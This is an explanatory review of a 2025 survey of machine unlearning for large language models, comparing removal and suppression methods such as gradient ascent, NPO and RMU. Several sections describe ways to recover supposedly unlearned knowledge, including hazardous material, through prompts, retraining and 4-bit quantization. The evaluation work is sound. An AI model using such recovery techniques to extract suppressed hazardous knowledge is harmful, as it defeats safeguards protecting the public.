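# "SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models" and the question of removal or suppression

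## What is this paper, and what does it mean by removal and suppression?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to change a trained model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The subject has grown quickly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models take in personal details, copyrighted books and dangerous technical material from their training text. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) surveys the methods and sorts them by whether their designers intended to take knowledge out of the model (removal) or to stop the model from showing knowledge it may still hold (suppression).

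A language model stores what it learns in billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Developers usually pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on a smaller, more selective set. Both stages embed knowledge deep in the parameters, as Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, and this makes the knowledge hard to isolate and erase. An administrator can find and delete a row in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one training example among a model's parameters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) build much of their argument on this point in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

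One reliable way to undo a document's influence on a model is to delete it from the training data and train again from scratch, because text that was absent from training cannot have shaped the parameters. Researchers call the result the retrained model, or sometimes the oracle, and judge unlearning against it. Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that a successfully unlearned model at least "behaves like" the retrained one. But retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and deletion requests keep arriving. Even a developer who handled them in batches might have to retrain many times.

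Methods that require less computation work on the existing model, and most of them need two collections of text. The forget set is the data or knowledge the developer wants the model to unlearn. The retain set is data the developer uses during unlearning to preserve what the model should still know. For a novel, the forget set might be the text of the novel and the retain set a sample of other fiction. Researchers then check the model's utility, meaning how well it still performs on everything outside the forget set. Without this check, a model that produced only gibberish would count as having unlearned the novel.

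### Authorship and status

Jie Ren, Yue Xing, Yingqian Cui and Hui Liu of Michigan State University wrote the paper with Charu C. Aggarwal of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. Ren has since finished a doctorate and become a postdoctoral associate at MIT, according to MIT FutureTech's *Jie Ren*. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that computer security researchers give to papers that organize existing research. Ren and colleagues review other people's studies and run no experiments of their own, so their conclusions depend on the quality of the experiments they cite.

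*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* appeared on arXiv, the preprint server, on June 10, 2025, and has only one version. It does not appear to have been published at a conference or in a journal. In December 2025 two computer science bibliographies, dblp's *Yingqian Cui* and the CSAuthors page *Jie Ren*, listed it only as a preprint, and later searches have found no other version. It is easy to confuse with *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025), by Ren, Dai and colleagues, an overlapping group. Unlike the SoK paper, that one reports experiments and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

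### A definition about outputs

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and these probabilities together form its output distribution. Let p* be the output distribution of the retrained model and p_u that of the unlearned model. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as the search for the p_u closest to p*.

Suppose the forget set is a short biography of an obscure author, and someone asks where the author was born. The original model might give the right town a probability of 90%. The retrained model was trained without the biography but with text about many other people, so it might spread its guesses over towns that suit the author's name and give the right one 3%. By the definition, the unlearned model should also give it about 3%. Forcing the probability to zero would overshoot, and so would training the model to refuse the question if the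 retrained model would have guessed. Closeness to p* also addresses much of the concern about utility, since the retrained model still performs well on everything else.

This definition covers only the model's outputs, so it cannot settle whether knowledge has been removed from the model or suppressed. Two models can answer the same prompts with the same probabilities while only one of them still holds the biography in its parameters. Requiring agreement on every possible prompt would narrow the gap, but testers can only try a sample. Even perfect agreement would not show how the two models respond to further training, which changes the parameters. A suppression method could therefore, in principle, meet Ren and colleagues' formal definition. Their taxonomy instead classifies methods by purpose, which is still useful because a method's purpose determines what evidence its designers need to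 provide. But "removal" in their sense is an aim, and showing that a method achieved it takes separate evidence. They themselves conclude that the main methods meant to remove knowledge suppress it in practice.

### The earlier distinction

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 that includes computer scientists and legal scholars, had already written a paper centered on the terms "removal" and "suppression". They first posted it in December 2024, six months before the SoK paper, and have extended it since. It is often cited as Cooper et al. It is not among the SoK paper's 122 references, and the two groups mean different things by the terms.

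Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for methods that target training data and come with some kind of guarantee. These include retraining from scratch and what they call structural removal, in which the developer trains the original model so that a later deletion requires retraining only part of it. Developers cannot apply structural removal afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Bogen and colleagues also include approximate methods with a mathematical proof that the result is similar to the retrained model, though researchers developed nearly all of these for simpler systems, such as classifiers that tell cats from dogs. They count most other methods as suppression, including those that change the model's parameters. They suggest that such methods have more in common with alignment, the training that steers a model toward acceptable behavior, than with unlearning.

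Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent differently from Bogen and colleagues. The method continues training the model with the usual loss reversed, so that the forget set becomes less likely. Ren and colleagues count it as a removal method because it is meant to undo what the model learned. Bogen and colleagues file early work on it under suppression because it lowers the chance of certain outputs without guaranteeing anything about the parameters. The claim that gradient ascent suppresses is therefore close to true by definition in Bogen and colleagues' usage, but in Ren and colleagues' usage it is a finding that experiments can support or overturn, which makes it more informative and easier to refute.

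The two groups also differ over what a method could remove. Bogen and colleagues limit removal to discrete pieces of training data. They hold that it cannot target "latent information", meaning patterns that the model picked up across many documents, such as a general idea of Spiderman. Ren and colleagues speak of removing knowledge as well as data. This is more ambitious and harder to define, because it is often unclear which documents should be left out of retraining for a given piece of knowledge. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would resolve this by reserving "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set and a result approximately indistinguishable from retraining. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests would then need another name. Their proposal would make the term more precise, but it would exclude many of the cases that made policymakers interested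 in unlearning.

### Which purposes call for which

Erasure requests are the oldest motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often called the right to be forgotten, lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data. Researchers commonly read it as covering trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading is still debated. If it is right, and someone objects that a company used their data without consent, removal is the natural remedy, and suppression doesn't address the objection. If they object that strangers can learn something about them, suppression comes closer to a remedy. The EU's Court of Justice set a loose precedent for suppression in 2019, when it ruled that Google should hide certain links from people searching within the member states but did not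 necessarily require deletion of the underlying data.

Neither removal nor suppression can substitute for the other. A model retrained without a particular phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also infer a person's health from an address and age in the prompt, using what it learned from similar people who didn't object to the use of their data. And a company that honors a deletion request must first decide what counts as the person's data, including whether a family photo counts, or a picture with the person in the background.

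Neither suppression nor removal handles copyright well, though suppression looks like the better fit because the usual worry is an output that resembles a protected work too closely. American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and no one has turned that test into a formula a program could apply. A filter strict enough to catch every Spiderman would also catch parodies, which the law may allow, and other heroes in red and blue. For removal, Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licenses. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did hold people's own snapshots, for instance from Disney World, and the model can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse on request. By the standard definition, CommonCanvas is already the retrained model, yet it still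 produces output a rights holder would object to.

Whether suppression is enough for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, depends largely on who holds the model's weights (its parameters). A company that keeps the weights closed and runs the model on its own servers handles every request, so it can add filters, watch for abuse and repair leaks. Suppression has a fair chance of working there. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it without the filters and train it further, so a developer who wants the knowledge to stay gone needs removal or something close to it. But it is hard to decide what to remove. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that had unlearned the subject. A user can also paste the missing facts into the prompt, and the model can then reason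 with them as if it had never unlearned them.

Ren and colleagues also cite an American legal reason for unlearning, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the safe development and use of AI. But an order of January 20, 2025 revoked it, nearly five months before they posted their paper. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains both the revoking order and a letter from President Trump confirming the revocation to the Speaker of the House. The concern behind the old order remains. Bogen and colleagues, who do note the rescission, find similar language in the EU's AI Act and in OpenAI's safety framework.

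### Whether suppression is enough

Even if the methods meant to remove knowledge mostly suppress it, Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in practice. Their argument is strongest when the model is closed and the complaint is about its outputs. If a rights holder objects to copied passages and no longer sees them, most of the complaint is resolved, whatever remains in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues partly agree. They write that in many cases suppression seems to be "what interested parties really care about", and they suggest that researchers who hope to influence policy should put more of their effort into it.

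Removal and suppression differ in their legal consequences. Where a statute requires a company to take data out of a model, a method that leaves the data's influence in place would probably not be enough, even if the model never outputs the data. Suppression can even work against deletion, because a filter needs some record of what it should block. Years before the current models, Facebook tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking victims to upload them to a separate tool so that it could recognize copies. Full removal still leaves the company legally exposed if the retrained model generates the same content anyway. Neither method controls what people do with an answer that looks harmless by itself, such as a single chemical reaction that completes a recipe the user already had.

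Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning of either kind will deliver full compliance, and they think judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made a reasonable effort. That seems a sensible standard for privacy and copyright, where one leak usually does limited harm that a company can compensate. It would be a poor fit for open weights and hazardous knowledge, where a single successful extraction may be all an attacker needs. Even this lenient standard requires measurement. For suppressed personal data, they expect the test to depend on how hard it is to extract the information from the model.

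## How does the paper sort the methods, and does the sorting hold?

Most surveys of unlearning sort methods by technique. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), for example, groups them mainly by whether the developer works on the training data, the parameters or the architecture. Ren and colleagues instead sort them by purpose. Their removal-intended class consists of gradient ascent, its many variants and task arithmetic, all of which change the model's parameters. The suppression-intended class is more varied, because a developer who only wants to control the output can intervene at any point between the prompt and the finished answer.

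### Methods meant to remove knowledge

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, and gradient ascent (GA) lowers it again for the forget set. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y after prompt x. GA trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_GA = the average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

This is the usual training loss with its sign flipped. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied the idea to language models and reported that larger models forgot chosen passages with little or no loss of general ability. But the loss has no lower bound. The logarithm of the answer's probability is about −0.1 at 90%, −4.6 at 1% and −13.8 at one in a million, and it can keep falling long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues,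 2024) found in experiments that, as a result, the model's utility quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish.

Developers usually add a term to hold the rest of the model in place:

L = L_GA + λ · L_retain

The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set or the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. Either way, the protection may not reach far beyond what the retain set covers. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) attributes unintended forgetting to unrepresentative retain sets and the missing floor.

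Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), changes the forget term itself. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · the average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r shrinks toward zero, so does the loss, which therefore has a floor. The practical difference lies in the gradient, the quantity that sets the direction and size of each training step. For each answer, NPO's gradient is GA's multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

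With β = 0.1, NPO starts out pushing exactly as hard as GA, because r is 1 and the factor is 1. If the answer is twenty tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and training cuts the probability of each to a little under a third of what it was, r falls to about 10^-10, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the twenty. Then r^β is 0.1 and the factor is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. NPO's push has fallen by more than four fifths, while GA's factor is still 1 even though the answer's probability is now close to zero.

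NPO slows the drift without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. They derived NPO from an alignment technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only the worse ones.

Ren and colleagues list several further refinements of GA. Some deal with gradient conflicts, where the forget term and the retain term pull the same parameters in opposite directions. One fix scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them. Second-order methods take more precise steps by accounting for how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. Selective methods apply GA only to the samples or tokens that matter. In the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988",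 plain GA lowers the probability of the date but also of "The author of" and "was born in", which the model must still be able to produce for every other author.

Task arithmetic gets to the forget set by a detour. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy knows it better than before, and then subtracts the resulting change from the original:

θ_unlearned = θ − λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ)

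Here θ is the full set of parameters and λ is the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning moves one parameter from 0.40 to 0.46, then with λ = 1 the unlearned model gets 0.34. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, point out that the fine-tuning loss has a lower bound, which makes overshooting less likely than with GA. The method assumes that learning more about the forget set moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as learning it originally did, and that little else lies along that direction.

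### Methods meant to suppress knowledge

Some suppression methods train the whole model, as GA does, but give it a new answer to learn. Refusal training uses "I don't know". Wrong-answer training uses a plausible falsehood, such as a different birthplace for the author, so the resulting model looks more like one that was never trained on the biography. A gentler variant lowers the probability of the right token and raises that of its closest competitor, which helps to avoid the gibberish.

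Input-based methods change the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. In-context unlearning adds examples with deliberately wrong labels to the prompt, along with correctly labeled ones that stabilize the model's behavior. A retrieval system stores the forget set in a searchable database and checks each incoming prompt against it. If it finds a match, it adds an instruction to keep the material confidential. Ren and colleagues also describe a method that detects prompts about the forget set and distorts their numerical encoding before the model processes them.

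Other methods work on hidden representations, the vectors of numbers by which each layer of the model encodes its input. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Its source is Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to strip models of knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Write h(x) for the representation of text x at a chosen layer, and h_original(x) for the same vector before unlearning. RMU minimizes

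L_RMU = the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · the average of ‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖² over the retain set

where u is a random direction fixed in advance, c sets the length of the target vector and α weights the retain term. Training drags the representation of every hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with, and holds the representations of harmless text where they were. An earlier version, called CUT, used a more deliberate target. Li and colleagues computed it by subtracting the representation of "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from that of "You are a novice at bioterrorism", and did the same for other topics.

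A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden representation as a few active features out of many, offers finer control. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that a person can name. The developer looks for features that are often active on the forget set and rarely on the retain set, and sets them to a negative value whenever the model runs. Other methods add new parts to a frozen model. The most common is LoRA, which leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, making the output Wx + BAx. GRUN, by the same first author as the SoK paper, adds a gate that opens mainly for inputs resembling the forget set. Ren and colleagues also put pruning in this group, where the developer locates neurons or weights tied to the forget set and deletes them.

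The last place to intervene is the output, where the model gives each possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. The method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* trains a helper model to memorize the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts a multiple of the helper's scores from the target model's. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the target model scores the right one 5 and the wrong one 3, which gives the right answer a probability of about 88%. The helper scores them 4 and 1. Subtracting 0.75 times the helper's scores leaves 5 − 3 = 2 for the right answer and 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer now leads with about 56%. This changes the answer without changing the target model. It also requires the developer to build a second model that has memorized the forget set, which would be hard to justify to someone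 who had asked for that data to be deleted.

### Does intention separate the methods?

Several methods are not in the class that their designers' stated goals would suggest. Li and colleagues describe CUT as removing hazardous knowledge. They trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden representations to check for any that remained, and concluded that the method does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially". Ren and colleagues nonetheless count RMU, its successor, as suppression. They also count *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* as suppression, though its stated goal is a model that "no longer possesses the unique knowledge" in the forget set. NPO counts as removal, but its designers' description would fit either label, because Zhang and colleagues describe unlearning in general as deleting the influence of data, while their own goal is a model that behaves like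 the retrained one.

In practice, Ren and colleagues seem to infer the intention from the mechanism. They treat LoRA as suppression whatever loss the developer trains it with, because the original weights stay frozen underneath. GA on the full set of parameters therefore counts as removal-intended, but GA through LoRA counts as suppression-intended, even with the same developer, loss and forget set. There is a good technical reason for suspicion, since anyone who detaches the module gets the original model back, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *FIT to Forget*. But this concerns what the method can achieve rather than what the developer intends. The point about detaching the module also stops being quite true if the developer adds BA into W before releasing the model, because the recipient then has only the altered matrix.

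Pruning poses the opposite problem. It deletes weights, which seems like removal, but the paper classes it as suppression. A method by Kim and colleagues that locates the parameters tied to the forget set and applies GA to them, however, is classed as removal. Deleting weights doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions thought to hold the knowledge. That is a fair reason to doubt that pruning removes the targeted knowledge, but the same doubt applies to GA on selected parameters.

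Yoon and colleagues also sort methods "by intent" in their position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, but they group them differently. They put GA and NPO under output suppression because both lower the likelihood of particular answers. They classify RMU as obfuscation, wrong-answer training as knowledge editing, and prompts and score subtraction as run-time interventions, and they give refusal training its own category. They admit that the categories overlap. None of these methods meets their strict definition of unlearning, which requires a guarantee that the resulting model is within a stated distance of the retrained model. The two groups both sort by intent but disagree about the most common method in the field, which suggests that intent is hard to infer from a method.

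Yoon and colleagues also give a case that is a problem for the whole removal class. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. A model that refuses to repeat those solutions would pass the usual tests of forgetting while keeping the skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, the unlearned model should lose it too. The retain term, which nearly every practical version of GA relies on, could then work against removal, because including mathematics in the retain set protects the skill that the deletion should remove.

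One objection to their standard is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that a developer can use a stand-in, such as a checkpoint saved before the disputed data was added, or make a more modest claim. They also call it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier comes with a guarantee. "Removal-intended" and "suppression-intended" are such qualifiers, but they come without a guarantee.

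More recent surveys have moved toward sorting methods by results. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses three levels of effect and places most gradient-based methods at the lowest, behavioral suppression. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the request, the intervention and the evidence separately, and warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. Sorting by results seems better for anyone choosing a method. Intention is still worth recording, but as part of the claim a developer makes in a particular case. A developer might use the same run of GA to stop a model from reciting a novel or to honor a deletion request, and any surviving influence of the novel would matter much only in the second case.

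The suppression half of the taxonomy holds up better because anyone can check where a method intervenes. A developer can also use the point of intervention to tell what access a method needs. Prompts work even on a model that the developer can only reach through someone else's service, subtracting scores requires access to the scores, and RMU requires access to the weights.

### What repeated requests cost

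Deletion requests arrive one after another, and a method that works for the first may not work for the hundredth. Ren and colleagues give the example of a method that reduces the model's utility by 3% with each request. After 20 requests the model keeps 0.97^20, or about 54%, of its original utility, and after 100 it would keep about 5%. They add that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%.

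Early work did not show this. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* found that forgetting passages in sequence worked better than forgetting them all at once. Later results are mostly worse, and even assuming a constant rate of damage may be too optimistic. Wuerkaixi and colleagues had a model unlearn five groups of invented authors in turn, using NPO with a retain term, and found that each round did more damage than the same deletion on a fresh model. The requests resembled one another, so earlier rounds had already partly erased the later groups, but the method still applied unlearning at the same strength to what was left.

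How fast utility falls depends heavily on the method and on what the researchers measure. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test of SimNPO, a simplified NPO, on four successive requests to forget news articles. Between the first request and the fourth, the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell by 37%, or about 14% with each further request. Adding a term that separates the representations of the forget set from the rest reduced the drop to 3%, but the forgetting then weakened over successive requests.

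Xu and colleagues went much further, putting Llama-3-8B through 300 requests, each covering very little text. After plain GA, the model did no better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice exam. After NPO, it scored 58%, against 66% for a comparison model that had never learned the forget set, a loss of less than a tenth of a percent per request. But on text of the same kind as the forget set, the NPO model's match with the comparison model fell to 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues' own method, FIT, skips redundant material, picks a harsher or gentler algorithm for each request and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. It scored 66% on the exam and 0.71 on the match with the comparison model. In this experiment, then, 3% was far too pessimistic for general knowledge and too optimistic for the material closest to what the model had to forget. The problem remains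 unsolved. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that two specialized methods, including Wuerkaixi and colleagues', fail to maintain both forgetting and utility as requests accumulate.

A developer can avoid the chain by going back to the original model each time and unlearning the whole accumulated forget set at once. This may take less compute than expected, since in one study that Ren and colleagues cite, unlearning a random 5% of the forget set gave comparable results. The other option is retrieval, where a new request only adds an entry to the database and the model never changes.

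Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, describe a filter that does not need to keep the forget set. For each unlearning request, their program groups the forget set by topic, has a language model write a one-sentence refusal rule for each group, and then discards the original text, keeping only the rules and a numerical summary of each topic. When a question is close to one of those topics, a language model uses the nearby rules to decide whether to refuse. This largely answers the objection that a filter must store the data it is meant to hide, although a rule about a named person would still reveal something.

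The filter's drawbacks fall on the people using the model rather than on the model itself. After all the requests, Pan and Wang's filter refused between 93% and 97% of questions about hazardous topics, but also about 3% of ordinary exam questions. That 3% does not compound as damage to the parameters can, though more rules presumably mean that more harmless questions fall close to one. Questions that reach the rule check also take extra computation. Pan and Wang count it as an advantage that a company can revoke a request by deleting its rules. This is useful to a product manager, but it confirms to the person who asked for deletion that the model still holds everything.

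Ren and colleagues looked at commercial products to learn whether users should have to submit a concept or a body of text, and found none that explicitly offered unlearning or claimed to have built it in. That finding dates from June 2025 and is not reliable evidence about the market at the end of 2026. It also depends a good deal on the word "explicitly", because under their taxonomy a chatbot company that blocks answers about someone after a complaint has already carried out suppression-intended unlearning, whatever it calls the feature.

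## Do the methods meant to remove knowledge remove it?

Ren and colleagues argue that these methods mostly don't remove knowledge. They point out that no theory guarantees removal in a language model and that nobody has direct evidence of it. They argue that gradient ascent (GA) and its variants suppress knowledge instead, citing experiments in which a prompt or further training brings forgotten answers back, how unlearned models represent the forget set internally, and the form of the GA loss.

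The SoK paper's argument from the loss is the weakest part of its case. It argues that minimizing the loss only makes the model err more when the prompt contains a forget-set question, which a suppression method also does. But the ordinary training loss also depends only on outputs, and minimizing it puts knowledge into the parameters. Reversing that loss could in principle take knowledge out. The paper adds that a model keeps more utility when the retain set contains questions worded like those in the forget set, because the retain term repairs the damage gradient ascent does to shared phrases. This is good evidence that gradient ascent is imprecise, but an imprecise method could still remove the knowledge it targets.

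### Prompts that recover answers

In the simplest experiments, researchers change the wording of the questions they ask an unlearned model. Many use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They first teach a model this material by fine-tuning, then have the model unlearn it. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a GA-unlearned model answered a full TOFU question wrongly but could answer correctly when given only part of it. Shortening the question adds no information about the answer, so the answer presumably came from the model. In another study they cite, an automated search for text to append to the question recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge. A third study found that knowledge was easier to extract from larger models, and easier to extract after unlearning with task arithmetic than with GA.

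Some tests of this kind reveal little about unlearning because they can make a model produce text it never learned. A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. A tester with access to the weights can add vectors that correspond to no words and optimize them until the model produces a particular text. Several studies took success at this as a sign that unlearning had failed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the test on models that had never learned the text. Getting Llama 2 to produce the TOFU answers took an average of 3.1 added vectors when the model had never trained on them, 3.0 when it had been fine-tuned on them and 3.3 when it had unlearned them with GA. None of the differences was statistically significant.

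Chen and colleagues also got models to produce 150 random characters by adding a single vector, and more than 400 by adding ten. No training set would have contained those strings, so they must have come from the vectors. Ren and colleagues accept this result and say such tests produce false positives. Ordinary text appended to a question can carry much less information than freely adjustable vectors, but the 54% figure is still hard to interpret without the same measurement for a model that never learned the facts.

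### Retraining on unrelated facts

Relearning tests have a similar problem. If researchers train an unlearned model on the forget set again and the answers return, they may simply have taught it the answers a second time. Counting the training steps this takes doesn't help much, because nobody knows how many would indicate removal.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been 1949. An unlearning method has fully removed the fact if the unlearned weights would give no clue as to which year was the true one. In symbols,

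I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original parameters, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate how much knowledge remains in the weights after unlearning, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They had the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't teach the model the year of another, so if accuracy on the held-out fifth recovers, the weights must still have held those facts. As a check, they invented people with random birth years and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

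Their main measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the held-out fifth. Retraining the original model as well means that practice with the question format should help both about equally.

Deeb and Roger tested GA with a retain term, RMU (which scrambles hidden representations) and training on wrong answers on Llama 3 8B. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. With every method, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts learned in pre-training, including dates of twentieth-century events and answers to general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. The retain term does not seem to have protected these facts, because retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates when they applied RMU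 so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%.

A recovery rate of 88% is slightly weaker evidence against the unlearning methods than it looks, because guessing alone gives a rate above zero. If the original model scores 70%, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 36%. Rescaling so that guessing counts as zero reduces 88% to about 81%. Related general knowledge could also help a model narrow down a date, and the check with a never-taught model doesn't rule this out for pre-trained facts because it used only the invented birthdays. Neither issue comes close to changing the conclusion for pre-trained facts.

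Deeb and Roger got a different result for the birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for GA with a retain term and for training on wrong answers. That is about the lowest rate to expect, given what a model never taught the birthdays scores. By this test, GA may have removed most of what the model had learned about them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, benchmarks that first add the facts by fine-tuning, like TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be in practice.

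A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it was only suppressed. Deeb and Roger showed that their test can detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then ran unlearning on the second half alone, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they expect the test to miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming.

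### Storing the weights at lower precision

Companies often quantize a model before deploying it, meaning they round its weights to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. They used news articles and the Harry Potter novels to test versions of GA and NPO with a retain term. At full precision, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

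The scores for the novels are easier to judge because they include one for a retrained model. Each score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| GA with a KL retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
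| NPO with a KL retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the models unlearned with a retain term look almost exactly like the retrained one, but at 4 bits they look much more like the original. The model unlearned with gradient ascent (GA) alone seems to pass, but it could no longer answer questions about the retain set either.

The explanation is arithmetic. With N bits, rounding replaces a weight w by

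Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = (the largest absolute weight in the group)/2^(N−1)

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so quantized values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change largely survives. Unlearning usually moves weights very little because developers use low learning rates to protect utility. The benchmarks Zhang and colleagues examined used peak rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with up to 0.0003 in Llama 3 8B's original training.

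This may be the strongest evidence for the SoK paper's conclusion, although Ren and colleagues mention it in only one sentence, as a deployment problem. Simple rounding uses no text, so the model cannot learn anything from it. Whatever the rounded model can recite must already have been in the weights after unlearning. Two rounding techniques that are more elaborate, and use some general text to reduce errors, gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

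As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues use a higher learning rate, but only on the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set. For GA with the KL retain term, this cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. With ordinary training on the retain set instead of the KL term, it also reduced the model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge to about zero.

### The unlearning signal

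Retraining and rounding don't explain what GA does to a model. For that, the SoK paper relies mainly on an earlier study by its first author and two of its other authors. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on part of TOFU, then made them unlearn some of it with either GA plus a retain term or NPO. They also set aside a group of TOFU questions that the models never saw.

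Before unlearning, the hidden representations of the forget set, the retain set and the never-seen questions overlapped. Afterwards, the forget set formed a separate cluster, while the other two stayed close together. There would be no reason for a retrained model to separate the forget set from the never-seen questions, since it would have seen neither. Clearer separation also went with better forgetting. Of the four combinations of model and method, the one with the clearest separation gave the fewest right answers on the forget set, and the one with the least separation gave the most.

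The GRUN study then combined an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, with a forget-set question about the author of an invented book. The combined prompt's representation moved toward the forget-set cluster, and the models got the ordinary question wrong more often. Thaker and colleagues had already reported a similar effect in a position paper that the SoK paper cites. The GRUN study interprets the forget set as an "unlearning signal" that leads the model to suppress its answers when it detects the signal anywhere in the prompt.

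The cluster is good evidence that the forget set still influences the model, but weaker evidence that the answers survive. GA trains the model on these questions, which could by itself mark them as different, and the model could still recognize a question after losing the answer. Deeb and Roger's results are a reason to take this seriously, because retraining after GA recovered little of their birthday data, which also consisted of invented facts taught by fine-tuning. The experiments behind the cluster also cover only synthetic data, two methods and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

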